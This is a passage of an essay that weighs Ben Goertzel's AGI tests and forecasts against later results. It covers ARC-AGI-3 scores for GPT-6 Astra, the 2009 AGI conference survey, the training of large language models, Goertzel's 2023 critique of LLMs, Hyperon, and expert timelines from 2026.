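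The society gave most attention to ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. The test is close to the video-game scenario in the 2012 roadmap, although that scenario used ordinary games with sound and moving pictures. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning state between requests.

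OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the standard setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared this score with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different setup. The fair comparison between the two models is 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large jump. Using the adapter may be fairer when comparing Astra with people, because a human player also remembers what they were thinking one move ago. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI.

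The full results also bear on cognitive synergy:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At low effort, Astra's score falls from 98.0% to 17.5% when it loses its memory of its own reasoning. This is roughly the pattern Goertzel and Wigmore described, in which one missing component makes the rest perform badly. The pattern isn't unique to Astra, since a setup built by Nvidia took the rival model Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. But the results count against the other half of their argument, because even the impaired Astra scored more than twice as high as Sol, and the benchmark clearly showed that something was missing.

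ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. The games in its test follow fixed rules towards fixed goals, unlike most of life, and it had said from the start that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The computer scientist Toby Walsh went further in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree*. He said that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. If Walsh is right, it is also harder to tell when AGI has been achieved than Goertzel expected.

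### Where the four tests stand

Machines have passed a text-only Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen asked people to chat with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, the judges chose it as the human 73% of the time. Five minutes is the length Turing used in his 1950 forecast, but it is much shorter than the Loebner Prize's 30 minutes. Few people took the result to mean that GPT-4.5 was an AGI, although Goertzel had named the Turing test as an example of how to recognise one.

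Exams are unlikely to be the main obstacle to a degree. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge in many subjects. The roadmap's high-school scenario needs no robot body but involves more than exams. The system would join a real class as a figure on a large screen, and assessors would consider how it worked with the teacher and other students as well as whether it learned the material. Goertzel's version of the student test needs a robot that attends classes for years, and there is no well-known case of one earning a degree that way.

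The evidence on the employment test is mixed, even for work done entirely on a computer. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench. The Next Web reports that in tests run by the research firm Artificial Analysis, Astra did better than its predecessor on long pieces of knowledge work but worse on banking support and on a benchmark that weights tasks by their economic value. These results fall well short of showing that machines could do most paid work, and they don't cover manual jobs.

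None of the Astra results in the AGI Society's report came from a robot, so they provide little evidence about the coffee test. Robots have done parts of the test separately. In January 2024 the company Figure showed a humanoid robot using a pod coffee machine after about ten hours of training on video. In 2025 another company, Physical Intelligence, showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. To pass, one robot would have to make coffee in an unfamiliar home and also handle the conversation during the visit. There is no well-known case of a robot doing this under the roadmap's full rules.

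According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the term AGI at first covered physical jobs such as making coffee or fixing a car, but most of the field moved to narrower definitions as progress in robotics lagged. Under those definitions, a company can announce AGI without a robot that could pass the coffee test.

### Scores for partial progress

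*A Definition of AGI*, from 2025, attempts to measure partial progress towards AGI, which Goertzel thought very difficult. It scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, and identifies the long-term storage of new memories as a critical weakness. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the scores don't describe current systems.

The total is a sum, so a system with perfect scores on nine of the ten abilities and zero on memory would get 90%, whereas multiplying the scores would give it zero. A fair score would probably lie between the two. GPT-5 was useful for many kinds of work despite its poor memory, but an employee who forgot each day's training by the next morning would struggle in most jobs, so a ten-point deduction is too small.

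In March 2026 a Google DeepMind group that included Shane Legg still saw no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI. The group's paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposed one based on human cognitive abilities. In the procedure described in Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI*, researchers test a system on tasks that were not in its training data, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, and see where the system falls within the range of human scores for each ability. Reporting each ability separately avoids the choice of weights that Goertzel had objected to in 2011, but it provides no single figure for how close a system is to AGI.

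## When and how did Goertzel expect AGI to arrive, and what happened?

The abstract of Goertzel's survey gives no date for the arrival of AGI. His dates come from talks and a study of expert opinion he helped run, and they depend on how he thought people would build AGI.

### 2020, if the money came

In a talk, Goertzel (2007) distinguished two routes to AGI. Researchers could find out how the brain produces thought and imitate those processes, or they could borrow ideas from cognitive science and design the system using computer science. He expected the first route to take until about 2040, because nobody understood how the brain does its higher-level thinking. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the futurist Ray Kurzweil extrapolated technology trends and estimated that a computer could emulate a brain sooner, in about 2029.

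Goertzel thought it quite possible that the computer-science route would produce powerful AGI by 2020 if somebody made a concerted effort to fund it. He thought it might take only five years if his own Novamente project got enough money "and everything went right". He joked that 2020 had "a nice ring to it", and said it is much easier to predict what will happen than when.

Novamente had been a spare-time project since 2001 and was about 40 percent complete. Its software agent operated in a simulated world, where it was learning to play fetch and to remember that a hidden object still exists. The plan was for it to learn as a baby does, from experience and a human teacher.

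AGI did not arrive by 2020, but it is hard to call the forecast wrong because it depended on funding that projects like Novamente mostly didn't get.

### What 21 specialists expected in 2009

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 people at the AGI conference in Washington in March 2009. Eleven worked or studied at universities, including six PhD students, and 17 were actively doing AI research. The participants gave dates for four milestones. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the online version of a paper that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published in 2016, lists the median dates for three of them, and the *AGI Safety Literature Review* gives the fourth.

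| Milestone | Median date for a 50% chance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Third-grade school exam | 2030 | Passed |
| Turing test | 2040 | Passed in a five-minute version in 2025 |
| Nobel-quality research | 2045 | A comparable result in mathematics in 2026 |
| Superhuman intelligence | 2045 | Only in some fields |

Two of these entries need qualifying. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that the organisers encouraged people who asked about the Turing test to think of a one-hour conversation, which is harder to pass than a five-minute one. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but solving the Navier–Stokes problem, as an OpenAI model did in September 2026, is a comparable achievement. If that solution counts, it came 19 years before the median date.

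Some of the participants' comments have held up better than the predicted dates. One pointed out that progress in language processing might let a machine pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a third-grader. Another thought Nobel-quality work might be easier than the Turing test, because a machine doing science doesn't have to hide its abilities.

The sample was small, and, as AI Impacts points out, people who attend an AGI conference are probably unusually optimistic about AGI. They also answered on paper without anonymity. Other groups gave later dates. At a different conference in 2011, 35 people gave a median of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence. In Müller and Bostrom's later poll, summarised in AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, people from the AGI conferences gave 2040, those from a conference on the philosophy of AI gave 2048, and those from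 a Greek AI society gave 2050. At a gathering of mostly mainstream AI researchers in 2006, 41 percent had said that computers would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence.

An optimistic sample ought to have given dates that were too early. On exams and research, its median dates were too late.

The participants were more wrong about money. They changed their predicted dates by only a few years when asked what $100 billion a year would do. Several thought so much money would slow the work by drawing researchers into administration, and several wanted modest sums spread over many approaches. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) report in *How long until human-level AI?* that participants were particularly sceptical of concentrating money on a few approaches. By 2025 the largest technology companies were spending several hundred billion dollars a year, much of it on data centres for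 the one approach that was producing the fastest progress.

A majority also favoured designs that integrated many techniques over any single technique, as did Goertzel. In *CogPrime*, Goertzel (2012) argued that his design, once completed, would reach human-level intelligence after a modest amount of experience with a body in a reasonably rich, human-like world.

### How LLMs took the lead

The LLM route began with one training method and a great deal of text. The network reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability for every word that could come next. (In practice it works with "tokens", which are often parts of words.) Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss:

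L = −Σ log P(next word | all the words before it)

If the passage continues "the cup fell off the table" and the network gave "table" a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the loss. If the network gave it only 0.05, the word adds 3.0. The training program changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have made "table" more likely. It repeats this for trillions of words.

Nobody has to tell the network which skills to acquire, because it learns those that help it predict text. Addition helps it predict the end of a sum, for example, and translation helps with a page printed in two languages. In 2018 OpenAI's first GPT model was the best available at some language tasks and did well at many others, with little change to the model between tasks. GPT-3, released in 2020, had over a hundred times as many weights as its predecessor. That year researchers at OpenAI also showed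 that the loss, a measure of prediction error, falls in a regular way as developers add weights, text and computing power, so a company could estimate in advance how much a larger model would improve.

Developers next used reinforcement learning. People compared the model's answers, and training made the preferred kind more likely, which turned a text predictor into the assistant ChatGPT in 2022. From about 2024, developers relied more on problems whose answers a program can check. The model made many attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of code, and training strengthened whatever led to the correct ones. Developers also gave models tools, such as web search and the ability to run programs.

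LLMs could discuss physics before any robot could reliably make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Goertzel had expected almost the reverse order, with Novamente's agent learning about objects first and language later.

Part of the reason was probably financial. According to Goertzel's theory of cognitive synergy, a design like CogPrime produces few impressive results until most of its parts work together. In 2007 he said that none of Novamente's customers wanted to pay for that long process. An LLM developer, by contrast, could show investors a better product each time it made its model larger.

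### Emergentist or hybrid?

In 2023 Goertzel classed LLMs as broadly emergentist, and the best evidence for this is a small network called OthelloGPT. Researchers trained it on sequences of moves in the board game Othello and gave it no information about the board. When they examined its internal activity, they could tell which squares held black discs and which held white. The network had formed a model of the board because the model helped it predict moves.

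The argument that current systems are hybrids is based on their use of tools. In one experiment that Goertzel describes, GPT-4's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 54 to 84 percent when it wrote short programs to check its answers. The interpreter that ran these programs follows explicit rules, so the improvement came from combining a neural network with a symbolic system.

Goertzel classified a system by which part coordinates the rest. He still counted it as an LLM if the LLM directed the tools and handled most of the communication with the user. That seems reasonable for a model that merely calls a calculator, since using one doesn't make a person a hybrid. It is less convincing when the symbolic part also helps train the network. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, learned by attempting proofs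 in a formal language while a proof checker accepted or rejected them. The checker's results shaped the network's weights, which is closer to the mutual help Goertzel wanted than a trained model looking up a fact.

### Goertzel's 2023 case against LLMs

In September 2023 Goertzel argued that improving LLMs step by step would not produce human-level AGI with the computing power anyone could obtain in practice. He accepted that an LLM might be an important component of an AGI, but not its centre. He reasoned that LLMs store knowledge as a huge collection of special cases, with weights that indicate which case applies, and develop abstract understanding only as an occasional side effect.

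Goertzel's most testable objection was that errors multiply over long chains of reasoning, because one piece of plausible nonsense can spoil every step that follows. If a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 36 percent of the time. He thought better prompts and tools would help, but it felt "very intuitively clear" to him that no variation on transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, would reach the level of PhD research.

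This prediction has failed in mathematics, assuming that OpenAI's internal model is still some kind of transformer, as seems likely. The Navier–Stokes proof is well beyond an ordinary PhD, and GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4 shows that the proof was not an isolated success. The arithmetic of multiplying errors was correct, but it assumes that nobody catches them. If a checker detects nine out of ten wrong steps and the model retries them, the chance of completing 20 steps correctly rises from 36 to about 90 percent.

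Checking also helps developers deal with hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to invent facts. Goertzel quoted a user who asked ChatGPT for references on the mathematics of lists and got five invented ones. He attributed the problem to the training method, which rewards a likely continuation whether or not it is true. A formal proof checker rejects invented steps, and failing tests expose much invented code. Success in mathematics and programming therefore shows that developers can work around hallucination, but not that they have cured it. Lawyers and historians have no equivalent of a proof checker.

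Goertzel also thought LLMs lacked creativity. He asked GPT-4 for an unrhymed poem about failure in the style of the Beat poets, without stanzas, and got stanzas full of clichés. He compared the result with a poem by Allen Ginsberg. He wrote that whatever LLMs did would always be "a judicious recycling of what they have seen before". A proof that did not exist when the training data was collected is strong evidence against this, at least if recycling means doing only tasks that people have already done.

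It is less clear how much of the proof's central idea was new. Live Science reported in September 2026, in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof has little to do with poetry, where Goertzel's complaint may still hold.

Goertzel conceded the Othello result on world models but called it a toy case. He thought LLMs' models of real situations were inconsistent patchworks, and ChatGPT answered fewer than half of the questions correctly on a test of spatial reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 tests this objection better than mathematics does, because a player has to work out how an unfamiliar game behaves. Astra's results there suggest that it can build a usable model of a new and fairly small world, but a household or a company is much larger,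 and its rules change.

Long software tasks are the best evidence on autonomy. In 2023, Goertzel described LLMs as programs rather than agents, and found early attempts to make agents from them, such as AutoGPT, extremely simplistic. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress on software tasks by how long they take a human expert. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on this measure in May 2026, meaning it succeeded about 80 percent of the time on tasks that take an expert that long. A model can't do this without planning and noticing when its plan has gone wrong.

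But Goertzel also had in mind goals that grow out of a person's life and change as the person develops. A coding agent pursues whatever goal its user types in, and no software benchmark measures that difference. It isn't obvious, however, that AGI requires goals that develop this way, and Goertzel's earlier definition, the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, doesn't specify where the goals come from.

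Goertzel's objection about memory has held up best. LLMs had no lifelong record of their own experiences, and he predicted that crudely attaching a memory store would not be enough for them to pursue long-term goals. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 still depend heavily on what the surrounding software preserves from one move to the next.

Goertzel also wrote in the 2023 paper that LLM companies would probably add external memory, planning with tools, and updates to the network as new data came in. He was largely right about the first two, but he misjudged how much they would improve a system built around an LLM.

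### Hyperon, and the forecasts of 2026

Goertzel's alternative is Hyperon, the successor to the original OpenCog software. It keeps its predecessor's shared knowledge network, the Atomspace. In Hyperon, the reasoning and learning processes are written in a new language called MeTTa and stored in the network, so the system can in principle inspect and rewrite them.

An LLM would occupy a separate "Neural Space" and exchange queries with the Atomspace through translation between English and MeTTa. Goertzel also proposed a training loop:

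1. The LLM writes some text, and the system translates it into logic.
2. The reasoning component draws new conclusions.
3. The system translates these back into English and retrains the LLM on them.

If the loop worked, the LLM would gradually absorb the results of careful reasoning. But the 2023 paper presents this as a design and reports no tests of it, and Hyperon has had no well-known result since then that matches the leading LLMs on a general benchmark. Hyperon is in much the same position as CogPrime was ten years earlier, except that the competition is now far stronger.

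Goertzel has nevertheless continued to expect AGI soon. At a conference in Panama in early 2024, he said that human-level AGI could plausibly arrive within three to eight years, or between 2027 and 2032.

Shane Legg's forecast is at the early end of that range. In November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg defines minimal AGI as a system that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, expects AGI within two to three years, as The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 in *'It's Soon'*. His definition is more demanding and requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is whether a system that knew only the science of 1911 could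 derive general relativity, which very few people could have done.

The Forecasting Research Institute got much later dates when it surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in April and May 2026. Its definition requires a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050, or 2047 among "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction.

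The 2050 date leaves out the cases in which AGI doesn't arrive this century. Half of 80 percent is 40 percent, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, and an even chance only some years later.

The experts of 2026 gave a later date than the AGI enthusiasts of 2009. Much of the difference comes from the two groups being asked different questions, since a machine can hold a convincing conversation long before it outperforms the best surgeons at diagnosis and the best lawyers at drafting. The 2026 panel may also have been too cautious. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest METR time horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Mythos reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.
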